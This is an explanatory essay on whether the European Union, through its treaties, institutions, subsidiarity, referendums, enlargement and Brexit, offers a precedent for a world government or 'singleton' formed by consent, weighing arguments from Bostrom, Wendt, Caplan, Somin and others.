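# The European Union as a precedent for a world government formed by consent

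## What a singleton is, and how the European Union came into the discussion

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in the early 2000s as a tool for thinking about the long-term future of humanity. The European Union (EU) is a union of 27 states that have agreed by treaty to make some of their laws in common and to obey them, in many cases even when they voted against them. It is not a singleton, because it has only about 450 million of the world's more than eight billion people and has powerful neighbours. But its members joined by choice, kept their own languages, parliaments and armies, and still accept a common authority over many of their affairs. The EU is therefore a natural place to look for evidence on whether a world government could form by consent and leave its members different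 from one another.

### The definition

Bostrom (2005) set out the idea in *What is a Singleton?*, a short paper that a philosophy journal published in 2006. He wrote that a singleton would be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

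A body that its members could dissolve whenever they liked would seem to lack the first power, and a body that could only make recommendations would lack the second. Bostrom points out that even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach.

Bostrom allows the agency to take many forms, of which world government in the ordinary sense is only one. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one that far surpasses human minds) that nobody was strong enough to thwart. It could even be a moral code, if enough people followed it and treated fellow followers better than outsiders, so that outsiders would benefit from joining. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) also lists "a stable alliance of leading powers", which is probably the form closest to the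 EU.

On his account, all of these can solve global coordination problems, in which everybody would do better by acting together but each party has a reason to go its own way. For a comparison with Europe, this means that a body can qualify without looking like a state, and that having a parliament, a court and a flag is not enough if the body cannot hold its members to a bargain when the stakes are high.

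Bostrom also holds that a singleton need not be monolithic, because the definition concerns only who makes the final decisions at the highest level. Below that level, many different independent agents could pursue unrelated goals, as the citizens of a liberal democracy do, and they or their elected representatives could decide what the singleton does. He warns against picturing an enormous, rigid human bureaucracy that keeps expanding its own powers. Some singletons would be like that, but others might do little more than guarantee security in the background, and he imagines a machine that does this so discreetly that the inhabitants hardly notice it. He adds that a singleton could let people experiment freely, because it could still intervene later if some development threatened its constitution.

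In Bostrom's picture, diversity survives because the singleton permits it or because its constitution happens to protect it, and nothing in the concept requires a singleton to leave anyone alone. In the EU, by contrast, the states came first, and at least on paper the common institutions have only the powers that the states gave them.

### Why someone might want a singleton, and why it might be a disaster

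The case for a singleton rests on problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve, of which Bostrom gives four. Arms races are expensive even when no war follows, and with future weapons a war could mean extinction. A race to colonize space could use up resources that a more orderly expansion would have preserved, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts. A state or small group might gain a decisive lead in some technology and use it to take nearly everything, whereas a singleton founded beforehand might have shared the gains more fairly. Finally, undirected evolution might favour forms of life that nobody would want to inherit the world.

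Bostrom devotes a whole essay to the evolutionary worry, the strangest of the four. He supposes that people can copy their minds onto computers and multiply at will. Minds that do nothing but work and reproduce might then crowd out minds that care about friendship, art and play. One country could protect the second kind with taxes and subsidies, but it would lose output and fall behind less scrupulous rivals, so the same selection would start again among countries. He concludes that only a singleton could steer the process. If he is right, a regional union could not do this however well its members ran it, because it would still be competing with other powers.

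However, a singleton could be bad. Bostrom observes that when a state goes bad, several things limit the damage. A state with a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors. Other states may invade or intervene, some of the population may leave, and inventions made abroad may filter in. People in the badly governed state may also see a more flourishing society and decide to copy it. A bad singleton would have none of these protections because there would be no other states, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever. A good singleton could reduce this risk by deliberately maintaining different societies and regional diversity within itself, which would partly replace the foreign competitors it no longer has.

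He also mentions more ordinary drawbacks, such as extra layers of bureaucracy, and the danger of war if one nation tried to create a singleton by force.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom later described world government as a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest group captured it, the people in charge might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He also thought that some people might see such a distant institution as less legitimate than their own state, and that its officials might drift away from the public interest. Critics of the EU have made both complaints for decades.

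### Precedents in Bostrom's texts

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thinks this is more likely true than not. He bases this partly on history. Human beings have organized themselves on ever larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to multinational organizations, "regional alliances" and various structures of international governance. If this trend continues, it ends in a singleton. He names the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at a limited form of world government, and notes that both grew out of world wars.

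The EU would presumably count as one of the regional alliances, but Bostrom does not name it or mention subsidiarity, the EU's rule about when to leave a matter to its member states. *The Future of Human Evolution* also mentions neither, though in it he appeals to the same trend and suggests that deliberate political initiatives between countries could gradually lead to a singleton.

The trend is weaker evidence for a union by consent than it may look. Many of the larger units on the list formed through conquest and others through negotiation, so the trend doesn't show how the last step would happen. An argument by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro has a similar gap. According to *Introduction* (Albert, Harste and colleagues, 2012), the opening essay of a journal issue on the world state, he inferred a coming world state from the falling number of separate polities over the centuries and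 millennia. But that number falls whether states merge voluntarily or by force.

In a later book, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) looks closely at consent under the heading of unification by treaty. He imagines a world in which several powers already have advanced machine intelligence, and asks what could stop them from agreeing to cooperate. Most of his obstacles are familiar from ordinary diplomacy. Verifying that nobody is cheating requires inspectors, who can also spy. Somebody has to punish cheating, even by a party that has already gained so much from it that it no longer cares how the others respond. The parties also have to agree on how to divide the gains. If two people could earn a dollar together but each insists on sixty cents, they won't reach a deal and both will lose out.

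Bostrom's answer to the problem of punishment bears directly on the European case. The parties to a treaty could set up an independent agency with enough police or military strength to enforce it even if one or several signatories resisted. Where the treaty covered the vital security interests of rival states, Bostrom argues, such an agency would in effect have to be a singleton. He therefore thinks a singleton could begin with a treaty, but only if the signatories create an agency that can overrule them on the matters they care about most.

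His historical example is the Baruch plan for controlling nuclear weapons, which the United States proposed in 1946. Under the plan, an international agency would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, and the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because he saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. He does not mention the EU when discussing the Baruch plan or unification by treaty, although EU members have faced the same choice between keeping a veto and accepting that others may outvote them.

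*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* mentions the EU only in its acknowledgements, as a source of research funding. Bostrom argues in the paper that some future technology might devastate civilization by default, and that general protection would require much stronger policing within states and much stronger global governance. He doubts that states could improvise an agreement in time, because holdouts and domestic opposition can delay one for decades, and by the time the last reluctant nation agrees, another may have changed its mind.

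Bostrom also says that the argument favours a capacity to settle the few international problems on which civilization depends, and that this capacity need not extend to making states cooperate on many other issues. This only loosely resembles the EU's principle of subsidiarity, because he adds that a dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would satisfy this argument equally well, whether or not other states consented.

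The idea of the EU as a precedent therefore came from elsewhere. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, drew the comparison explicitly in a 2003 article, where he argued that a world state is inevitable. He defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence, and he thought a completed EU would be a world state if it extended over the whole globe.

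An older connection comes from Immanuel Kant, who warned against a universal monarchy but favoured an always more extended union of states. Albert and colleagues find his phrase again in the "ever closer union" of the Treaty of Rome, the founding treaty that six European states signed in 1957. The echo in the preamble proves little about what the signatories intended, but it may help explain why people interested in world government found the European project familiar from their reading.

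### The European Union in outline

The EU is supranational in many of its activities, meaning that its decisions bind its member states, sometimes even those that voted against them. Its authority comes from treaties between those states. The two main ones are the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Every member state has to ratify a change to either treaty before it takes effect.

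Four institutions do most of the work of governing the EU. The European Commission has one member from each state, and its members are supposed to serve the common interest and take no instructions from home. It proposes nearly all EU laws and checks that states apply them. The Council consists of ministers from the national governments. The European Parliament has 720 members, whom citizens elect directly every five years. Most laws need the agreement of both the Council and the Parliament. The Court of Justice, with one judge from each state, interprets the treaties and the laws. It can rule that a state has broken EU law and, if the state persists, order it to pay a penalty. The presidents and prime ministers also meet as the European Council, which is a different body from the Council, to set the EU's general direction, but they do not pass laws.

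How easily the members can outvote one another depends on the subject. Taxation, most of foreign and defence policy, and the admission of new members require unanimity, so each government has a veto. The Council decides most other legislation by qualified majority, which normally means at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A group that wants to block a proposal by its share of the population must contain at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy cannot stop a law on their own, even though they have well over 35% of the population between them.

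Two principles in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union limit what the institutions may do with these procedures. Under the first, conferral, the EU has only the powers its member states have given it in the treaties, and every other power stays with the states. An EU law therefore needs a basis in the treaties, however useful it would be.

Subsidiarity governs the use of powers that the EU shares with its members, such as those over the environment and transport. The EU may act only if the member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves, whether nationally or through their regions and towns, and the EU can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. Pollution in a river that flows through several countries clearly justifies common action, while a city's bus timetable does not. Most proposals fall between these examples and depend on political judgement as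 much as on law, though national parliaments can object to a proposal and the Court can annul a law. The principle does not apply where only the EU may legislate, as on the customs union, trade policy towards other countries, and monetary policy for countries that use the euro.

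## The arguments for and against the comparison

People who cite the EU as a model for the world seldom spell the argument out. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. European states formed the EU by agreement, without any of them conquering the rest.
2. They stayed different from one another.
3. The EU has enough authority over its members to resemble a singleton in the respects that matter.
4. What worked for one region could work for the world.

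So a singleton could form by consent and leave its members different.

The weak version of the argument concludes only that a world union formed by consent is possible. One case is enough to show this if it is the right kind of case, so the weak version depends mostly on the third step. The strong version concludes that the EU makes a world union likely. Showing this takes more than one case, because it requires a cause that led to union in Europe and would do the same elsewhere.

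Campbell Craig uses the weak reading in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (Craig, 2008). Many people think that countries with different ideologies and cultures could never accept a common authority. Craig replies that seventy years earlier, anyone who predicted a political and economic union of France and Germany would have seemed insane. This is a good answer to those who think world government is too far-fetched to discuss, but it gives no reason to expect a world government.

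### Wendt and the "completed" EU

Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State is Inevitable* that two pressures lead towards a world state. War grows more destructive as states copy one another's weapons, which makes it more dangerous to live without a common authority. People also want recognition, meaning that others accept them and their groups as having rights, and nobody's recognition is secure as long as each state may decide for itself when to kill foreigners. He thinks these pressures push the world through stages, from a war of all against all, through mutual respect for sovereignty, peaceful settlement of disputes and collective defence, to a world state. He guesses that this will take one or two centuries.

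Consent matters in this theory because forced recognition is worth little. Wendt expects that a world empire that denied its subjects equal standing would face revolts until it broke up. But he allows that a conqueror could reach a stable world state by later granting its victims full equality, so the founding need not be voluntary. Diversity matters for a similar reason, since groups will settle into a larger identity only if they are accepted as they are.

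The world state Wendt describes is looser than the word "state" suggests. Only organized violence would have to come under common control. Members could keep control of culture, the economy and local politics, with subsidiarity as the operating principle. They could also keep their national armies and handle enforcement for the world state, perhaps along the lines of NATO. It would not need a single leader, only a procedure for making binding decisions. Wendt thought the EU was already close to meeting these requirements within its own region, so he could treat a "completed", global EU as a world state.

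Wendt's comparison depends on the EU being "completed". His later talk, published as *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (Wendt, 2015), lists the consolidation of the EU as one of three signs that the world is moving toward a world state. It also says that EU members have handed over less control of their armed forces than of anything else. By Wendt's own definition, control over armed forces is what makes something a state. He expected further consolidation in security before long, but the EU as it stood supported the rest of his case and not this central point.

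The European Union also differs from Wendt's world state over the right to leave. Wendt argues that a system of collective defence among sovereign states is unstable, partly because it has no right to stop a member from seceding and arming itself for attack. A world state could stop it. His position is consistent with formation by consent, since states might well agree to join a union that they could never leave. But the European Union gives its members a legal way to leave, which the United Kingdom has used.

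Wendt also names the memory of two world wars as an important source of European integration. He suggests that the whole world may come to share similar memories, such as those of a regional nuclear war. If a world government would require a catastrophe like that, the European path is a much less attractive model than it first looks.

### Subsidiarity and the liberal end point

Wendt treats subsidiarity as one way to make a world state tolerable, while Frederick Lee makes it the foundation of world government. Lee's *Global Institutional Choice* (2010) argues that the EU's principle "both compels and cabins a world government". It compels one because no nation can solve some problems alone, such as climate change and financial crises that spread across borders. It confines one because a higher authority must overcome a presumption in favour of local regulation. Even for global tasks, Lee's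 version of the principle leaves room for treaties, bargains between private parties and organizations such as Greenpeace alongside a central body.

Lee's proposal is attractive because a single test serves both purposes. But somebody has to apply the test, and in a dispute between a world government and one of its members, each would have an interest in the answer. Lawyers and political scientists have also taken an interest in subsidiarity, and Krisch and Jachtenfuchs (2016) introduced a journal symposium on the principle in global governance.

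The most recent support for the comparison comes from the study of human extinction. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) ask whether the risk of extinction is likely to fall after the next few centuries, which affects how much the future is worth. If the risk stays at one in six per century, a figure they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, humanity has about an 84% chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. They think the risk will fall because several theories of international relations predict a "world system of governance", a set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority people regard as legitimate, and makes cooperation much easier.

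The EU has been cited as an example of how lasting peace could come about without a world state. In liberal theories of international relations, trade makes war expensive and creates a demand for common rules and for bodies to settle disputes. Those bodies are hard to set up but easy to maintain, so states tend to stay in them. Democracies also rarely fight one another, and trade, shared institutions and democracy strengthen each other. The founders of the European Coal and Steel Community, the EU's predecessor, pooled the materials for making weapons so that France and Germany could not easily go to war again. In these theories, the process ends in a world union of states so intertwined that conflict between them is virtually impossible, as in the EU.

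Jebari and Adler then argue that such a union would make extinction less likely. Wars between great powers, the only wars likely to use enough nuclear weapons to threaten the species, would become rarer, as would the rivalry that leads governments to rush to develop dangerous technology. They say the union would slow both biological weapons programmes like the Soviet one, which accidentally released anthrax in 1979, and an arms race in artificial intelligence. Countries that trusted one another could also cooperate on projects that would otherwise look threatening, such as a system for deflecting asteroids, which might also be able to steer one towards an enemy.

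Jebari and Adler treat an EU-style union as equivalent to a world state for these purposes. I expect Wendt would object, since he regards every arrangement without a common monopoly of force as a stage on the way to a world state. Craig sets out the objection with European examples. The EU could not stop Britain from taking part in the Iraq war, and it could not stop the nearby war in Bosnia. A world union with no more control than that over its strongest members would reduce the risk of war between great powers only while they wanted peace. Jebari and Adler could answer that the union works by changing what states want. France and Germany, for example, don't need to be restrained because they have no plans to fight. That may be true of Europe, but nobody knows whether it would be true of the United States and China.

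### The loss of the outside world

Some sharp critics of world government accept that a world union could form much as the EU did. In his chapter on totalitarianism in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan calls the EU the most striking example of countries surrendering sovereignty. He says that its peoples had moved "perhaps half-way to regional government" without military conquest, and he thought Europe might be as unified as the United States within a century.

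He suggests how the EU could lead to a world government. If the EU trades freely within its borders but restricts trade with outsiders, other countries will be tempted to form their own trading blocs. Economic unions tend to grow into political ones, as the European Economic Community grew into the EU. Once people are used to the idea of gradual, peaceful unification, the rival blocs might eventually merge.

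Caplan means this as a warning. On his account, the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century had trouble with succession. The Soviet Union and China were very secure under Stalin and Mao, even while millions starved, and changed course only when leaders who had lost faith in the system came to power. Those leaders had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the foreign example, but it would then stagnate and fall behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government, like Bostrom's bad singleton, would face no foreign example and no rivals, so it could stagnate without endangering its rule.

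He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He admits that these are guesses, and he wrote on the blog Econlib in 2008 that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. Still, the gap between the last two figures suggests how much he thinks the risk depends on whether other independent countries exist.

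Caplan does not think that forming a world government by consent would stop it from becoming totalitarian later. Bostrom suggested to him in correspondence that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that major steps towards world government will happen democratically or not at all, so the main danger is that a democratic one decays. If he is right, the EU's peaceful founding doesn't show whether a world government would stay democratic. The EU's later record can't settle the question either, because the EU has always had free countries next door and a world government would have none.

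The law professor Ilya Somin worries that a world government could govern badly, as well as that it could become tyrannical. He first made his case in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017) and later reworked it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. His objection stems from his support for free trade and something close to open borders. People can now "vote with their feet" by moving to a better-governed country, but nobody could emigrate from a bad world government. He thinks moving is a better kind of choice than voting, because a single vote almost never changes an election, while a decision to move nearly always changes the mover's life.

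His other worries come from a world government's size and permanence. Voters who know little about their own country's policies would know even less about the world's. Even a 1% yearly chance of collapse into dictatorship would add up to about 63% over a century.

Somin concedes that a world government might improve things by removing barriers to moving between countries. The EU has done this among its members, whose citizens can live and work in one another's countries. But he notes that many governments restrict movement even within their own borders, and a world government might do the same. He is also wary of relying on a federal constitution to limit the centre strictly, because central power in the United States, Canada and Australia has tended to grow over time, especially in crises. The same tendency could weaken Lee's presumption in favour of local regulation.

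Somin's alternative is agreement among a few large powers, each big enough to know that the deal would collapse without it. He counts the EU among these powers, alongside the United States, China, India and Japan. He also points to voluntary agreements that have worked, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which cut the pollution that damages the ozone layer. Somin can therefore accept the EU as one of several large powers and still think it is a bad model for the world.

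Craig takes a reply to Caplan and Somin from the political theorist Daniel Deudney. Governments often use foreign threats to justify heavy taxes, conscription and the suppression of dissent, but a world government would have no foreign enemies to use as an excuse. I find this only half convincing. Having no foreign enemies would remove one common motive for repression, but Caplan and Somin are worried about a government that has already turned bad, and such a government would only benefit from the absence of outsiders.

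### Power, restraint and plurality

John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, doubts that a peaceful world union could form. Realists explain what states do mainly by their need for security in a world without a common ruler. As Jebari and Adler report Mearsheimer's view, states must compete for power because nobody else will guarantee their survival, and international institutions serve the interests of powerful states. A state that wants to keep its sovereignty will therefore not submit peacefully to an institution through which another state projects its power.

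If this is right, the EU's institutions last because they serve the interests of its strongest members, and would weaken if they stopped doing so. Jebari and Adler say that liberal theorists dispute this claim, but don't discuss it further. They spend longer on another of his arguments, that oceans prevent any state from dominating the whole world, and reply that modern technology has made oceans easier to cross. But that argument is mainly about conquest, so anyone defending the possibility of a union by consent needs to answer the claim about institutions instead.

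Deudney accepts the realist's concern with violence but proposes a different remedy. According to Jebari and Adler, he wants to demobilize the most destructive weapons, separate their parts, slow down their use, and require several independent authorities to agree before anyone could use them. No central state would hold the weapons, and every country, including the strongest, would depend on the arrangement for its security. Craig describes Deudney as an advocate of formal world government in the form of a small, federal world republic. The two accounts differ mostly in what they call the arrangement. In both, the body would have a narrow task and would work by restraining its members, so it resembles the old pooling of coal and steel more than today's EU, which makes laws on subjects as varied as fisheries and data.

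Korab-Karpowicz (2018) argues in *Why a World State Is Unnecessary* that sovereign states can form a society without a government, bound by international law and shared norms, and that they remain sovereign when they choose to join international organizations. He adds that having many states supports diversity of character and culture. He also draws on Kant, who feared that laws lose their force as the territory they cover grows, so that a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then break apart. Someone who agrees could welcome the EU as proof of how far sovereign states can cooperate, but deny that it is a step towards a government above them.

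### Does history point towards a world union?

Supporters of the strong reading often appeal to the long decline in the number of independent political communities. Wendt cites Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 in 1000 BC, against about 200 states today. (In his later talk he dates the larger figure to 5,000 years ago, which suggests how rough the estimate is.) He calls the fall striking and takes it as initial evidence that the world is developing in a definite direction.

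Economic integration has come with more and smaller states since 1945, whereas in the nineteenth century it came with fewer and larger ones. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, count 125 sovereign states in 1820, 54 on the eve of the First World War, and more than 190 today. Trade grew in both periods, from about 2% of world output in 1820 to 8% a century later and over 20% by 2010.

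Their explanation covers the EU. They imagine a world of many small localities, each with its own preferences about schools, welfare and other public services. Borders hamper trade because rules differ on either side. A large country removes borders and spreads the fixed costs of government over more people, but everyone in it gets the same services, whether or not these suit them. When transport becomes cheaper, there is more potential trade, so borders do more harm. At first the most efficient response is to enlarge countries, sometimes by conquest. Eventually countries become so big that their services fit people badly. It then becomes worth paying for a second layer of government, a union that sets common rules for the market and allows the countries inside it to be small again.

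This model predicts that the number of states will rise as economic unions spread. Eventually the whole world belongs to a single economic union, though a regional union may come first if some places are closer together than others. Gancia and colleagues also tested the model on data from 1870 to 2010. Growth in trade predicted territorial expansion before the Second World War but not after it, and members of the world trade system were more likely to shrink. They call this evidence far from conclusive.

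The model suggests that a world union like Europe's could preserve diversity, since people in the model form a union partly so that they can keep living under different governments. It gives much less reason to expect such a union to have the authority of a world government. The union in the model regulates markets but has no army and no power to stop a member from building one, so a world that reached the model's end point could still be far from a singleton.

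Wendt defends the trend by arguing that the new states came out of empires that had denied their subjects recognition, and that peoples have to gain recognition before they can freely bind themselves to anything larger. This seems right about decolonization, since a colony could hardly consent to a union on its own behalf. But if both a fall and a rise in the number of states support his theory, the number can't be used to test it.

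Bostrom replies that a few decades are little evidence about a trend that has lasted for thousands of years. That is fair, but the EU comes from the same few decades. Anyone who discounts the new states because they are recent should be equally careful about using the EU as evidence.

The number of states is a poor measure of European integration, because the EU's 27 members still count as 27 states. The total would stay the same if they handed most of their powers to common institutions or took them all back.

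### The facts in dispute

The two sides disagree partly about values, such as how to weigh a small chance of permanent tyranny against a small chance of extinction. The EU's history can help with several matters of fact on which they rely, but not much with these questions of value.

One issue in the comparison is how free EU members have been to join and leave. Somin and Caplan fear an authority that nobody can escape, and Wendt's world state could keep its members by force. If European governments accepted common rule partly because they could leave, the EU is evidence for a different kind of union from the one either side describes.

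Supporters and critics also make different predictions about power. If Mearsheimer is right, common rules should bend when a strong member has a vital interest at stake. Lee relies on subsidiarity to limit a higher authority, while Somin expects crises to weaken such limits. The EU has had large members and several crises, so its record can be checked against these predictions.

Finally, the comparison is weaker the more Europe owed to circumstances that the world as a whole could not reproduce. Caplan's account of how unions spread depends on outsiders either wanting to join the existing bloc or forming another to compete with it. That may explain how the world could come to have five or six large unions, but not why the last two would merge.

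## How far the EU rests on consent, and what Brexit shows

Every member of the EU joined by signing a treaty, which its own parliament or voters approved. None joined because the existing members had invaded it or threatened to. This sets the EU apart from most large states in history, but consent can be more or less free. A government may sign because it likes the terms or because staying outside has become too damaging, and its voters may want neither to join nor to stay out.

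### From six states to 27

In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority. The following year France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty of Paris, creating the European Coal and Steel Community, from which the EU grew. Most people saw its purpose as restraining Germany, according to *Economic and Political Integration*, a university lecture on the EU's development (Slantchev 2004).

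The six then tried to create a common army. The United States wanted West Germany to rearm against the Soviet Union, and in 1952 the six signed a treaty for a European Defence Community. The French parliament refused to ratify it. As Slantchev explains, denying Germany sole control of its coal and steel was easier than creating a military command that a German general might one day lead. The refusal is good evidence that consent was real, since France could reject a plan that its most powerful ally was pressing on it. It also meant that the union developed without control over armed force.

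Later treaties went further in economic matters:

- The Treaty of Rome (1957) created the European Economic Community, with a customs union and the aim of a common market.
- The Single European Act (in force from 1987) removed national vetoes over many of the market's rules.
- The Maastricht Treaty (signed in 1992) turned the Community into the European Union and prepared the way for a single currency and a common foreign policy.
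- The Lisbon Treaty (in force from 2009) extended majority voting again, strengthened the European Parliament and set out for the first time how a member could leave.

Because treaty change requires unanimity, every government that lost a veto had first agreed to lose it.

Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Greece in 1981, Spain and Portugal in 1986, and Austria, Finland and Sweden in 1995. Ten countries, most of them formerly communist, followed in 2004, then Bulgaria and Romania in 2007 and Croatia in 2013. Britain's departure reduced the number of members from 28 to 27.

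The veto over admissions likewise gives each member power over applicants. President Charles de Gaulle of France twice kept Britain out in the 1960s. The country now called North Macedonia changed its name in 2019 to end a Greek veto, but Bulgaria imposed its own the next year. Hungary long held up Ukraine's negotiations. In October 2026, after Hungary relented, the ambassadors of all 27 members approved a further step for Ukraine and Moldova, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are ready to open Clusters 2 and 3* (2026). Euronews published *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine* (2026) the following month.

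Applicants have little say over the rules they must adopt to join the EU. The European Commission grades each candidate in 33 areas of policy, and the candidate has to change its laws until they match the EU's. European Western Balkans' *Montenegro and Albania make strong progress, while others stagnate* (2026) converted the Commission's latest grades into scores from 1 to 5. Montenegro scored 3.98 and Albania 3.31, compared with 3.13 for both Serbia and North Macedonia, 2.11 for Kosovo and 1.67 for Bosnia and Herzegovina.

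Under the European Commission's timetable, Montenegro could finish negotiating by the end of 2026 and sign an accession treaty in June 2027. Albania could finish negotiating by the end of 2027, and Moldova and Ukraine by the end of 2028. *Izvješće EK o napretku aspiranata na članstvo u EU-u* (Vukadin, 2026), an article in a Croatian newspaper, reports this timetable.

Joining the EU today is therefore more like accepting a standard contract than negotiating a constitution. Candidates can still decline to join, and some have. But if a world union grew the same way, its founders would write most of the rules, and other countries would have to accept them or stay out.

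### When voters said no

The six founders ratified the treaties of Paris and Rome through their parliaments, without referendums. Later governments held referendums more often. Nine of the ten countries that joined in 2004 held one first, and all nine voted to join. The referendums in which voters said no are a better test of consent, because they show what happens when people refuse.

| Country and year | Question | Result | What followed |
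|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1972 | Join the Community | 53.5% No | Norway stayed out |
| Denmark, 1992 | Maastricht Treaty | 50.7% No | Exemptions for Denmark |
| Denmark, 1993 | Maastricht with the exemptions | 56.7% Yes | Denmark ratified |
| Norway, 1994 | Join the EU | 52.2% No | Norway stayed out |
| Ireland, 2001 | Nice Treaty | 53.9% No | Declarations on neutrality |
| Ireland, 2002 | Nice Treaty | 62.9% Yes | Ireland ratified |
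| France, 2005 | EU constitution | 54.7% No | Governments dropped the text |
| Netherlands, 2005 | EU constitution | 61.5% No | Governments dropped the text |
| Ireland, 2008 | Lisbon Treaty | 53.4% No | Guarantees for Ireland |
| Ireland, 2009 | Lisbon Treaty | 67.1% Yes | Ireland ratified |

The EU has left alone the countries that refused to join, most recently Iceland. In August 2026 Icelandic voters rejected a proposal to restart membership talks by 52.8% to 47.2%, on a turnout of 82.5%. The prime minister, whose government had called the vote, said there would be no further talks during the government's term, according to Xinhua's *Icelandic gov't not to pursue further EU accession talks* (2026).

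A member that rejects a new treaty stops all the others from going ahead with it. Three times, after voters rejected a treaty, their government obtained some concessions and held a second referendum.

Denmark got the most concessions. The other members agreed that it could stay out of the single currency, common defence and parts of the cooperation on justice and citizenship. Danes who had voted No over the currency could reasonably feel they had won.

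Ireland got less before its second vote on the Nice Treaty in 2002. The text of the treaty, which prepared the EU's institutions for the eastern enlargement, did not change. The EU declared that the treaty did not threaten Irish neutrality, and the Irish government added a clause to the constitution that barred the country from joining a common EU defence. Turnout rose from 35% to nearly 50%. No votes stayed at about 530,000, while Yes votes doubled from roughly 450,000 to 900,000. Few people seem to have changed their minds, and the second result came mostly from people who had not voted the first time.

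When Ireland voted again in 2009, the Lisbon Treaty was also unchanged, but Ireland had received guarantees on tax, neutrality and abortion. The other governments had also promised that every country would keep its own member of the European Commission, which the treaty would otherwise have shrunk. That was a real concession, and it still holds for all 27 members. But Ireland had suffered a banking collapse between the two votes, and isolation in Europe looked much more frightening than it had in 2008.

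The response to the French and Dutch votes against the constitution is the hardest to reconcile with consent. Governments gave up the constitution, then put most of its content into the Lisbon Treaty. They kept the new voting rules, the longer-serving president of the European Council, the stronger Parliament, the legal force of the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the right to leave. They removed the word "constitution", the articles on the flag and anthem, and the title of foreign minister. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, the former French president who had led the drafting of the constitution, wrote in 2007 that its institutional proposals were all in the new treaty, only in a different order. France and the Netherlands ratified Lisbon through their parliaments, without another referendum.

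Critics say that governments would accept only a yes in the end, and governments did repeat only the referendums they lost. But most of the other members had already ratified the constitution, two of them (Spain and Luxembourg) after referendums of their own, and it isn't obvious why French and Dutch voters should have decided the matter for everybody. Nicolas Sarkozy had also told French voters before they elected him president in 2007 that he would put a shorter treaty through parliament.

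The defenders are right about Denmark, and the critics have a good case about the constitution. Ireland falls between the two. Nobody forced the Irish to vote Yes, but we don't know what would have happened if they had voted No again. The evidence that governments consented is stronger than the evidence that their peoples did, because no government has had to accept a treaty it refused to sign. In a union of nearly 200 states, the last country to refuse would be holding up far more people than Ireland did, so it would probably face more pressure.

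### Why the states agreed

If European governments agreed for reasons that would also apply to the world, their agreement is a useful precedent. Historians and political scientists have proposed several reasons for that agreement.

One factor was fear of the Soviet Union. Western Europe integrated during the Cold War, under American protection. The United States gave it about $13 billion in Marshall aid between 1948 and 1952 and pressed the recipients to cooperate with one another. American troops reassured France that a stronger Germany would not be a threat, so the French felt safe helping it recover. On this account, the Europeans were able to build a union without a common army partly because American troops were already in Europe.

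In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Andrew Moravcsik studied five major bargains, from the Treaty of Rome to Maastricht, and argued that governments mostly pursued the commercial interests of their own farmers and manufacturers. In his account, the governments that most needed a deal made the largest concessions. Governments then gave powers to common institutions to make it harder for one another to go back on their promises.

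De Gaulle's veto of British membership shows how the explanations differ. Slantchev says de Gaulle wanted to use the Community to increase France's influence in the world, and feared that Britain would get in the way and let American influence in. Moravcsik thinks he was mainly protecting French farmers, who stood to gain from high common food prices that Britain would have opposed.

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), Ernst Haas argued that past integration pushes states to integrate further, because integration in one industry creates problems that only integration in neighbouring ones can solve. A common market in steel works badly, for example, if railways charge more to carry foreign steel than domestic steel. Companies and trade unions also start to lobby the new central institutions and come to depend on them. Haas later lost confidence in the theory, partly because de Gaulle had shown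 that a determined national leader could stop the process.

The timing of events doesn't fully support any of these accounts. The Maastricht Treaty, the euro and the largest enlargement all came after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which suggests that the Soviet threat wasn't essential to integration. But fear of Russia was one reason the eastern countries wanted to join, and it is plainly one of Ukraine's.

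Iceland's vote against restarting membership talks suggests that an outside threat is not always enough to move voters toward joining the EU. ABC News' *Icelandic voters reject a proposal to restart negotiations* (2026) reports that the government brought the referendum forward after President Donald Trump repeatedly said "Iceland" by mistake when talking about his designs on Greenland. Supporters of the talks argued that membership would give the country more protection. Opponents worried about fishing rights and noted that Iceland already had access to the single market without membership.

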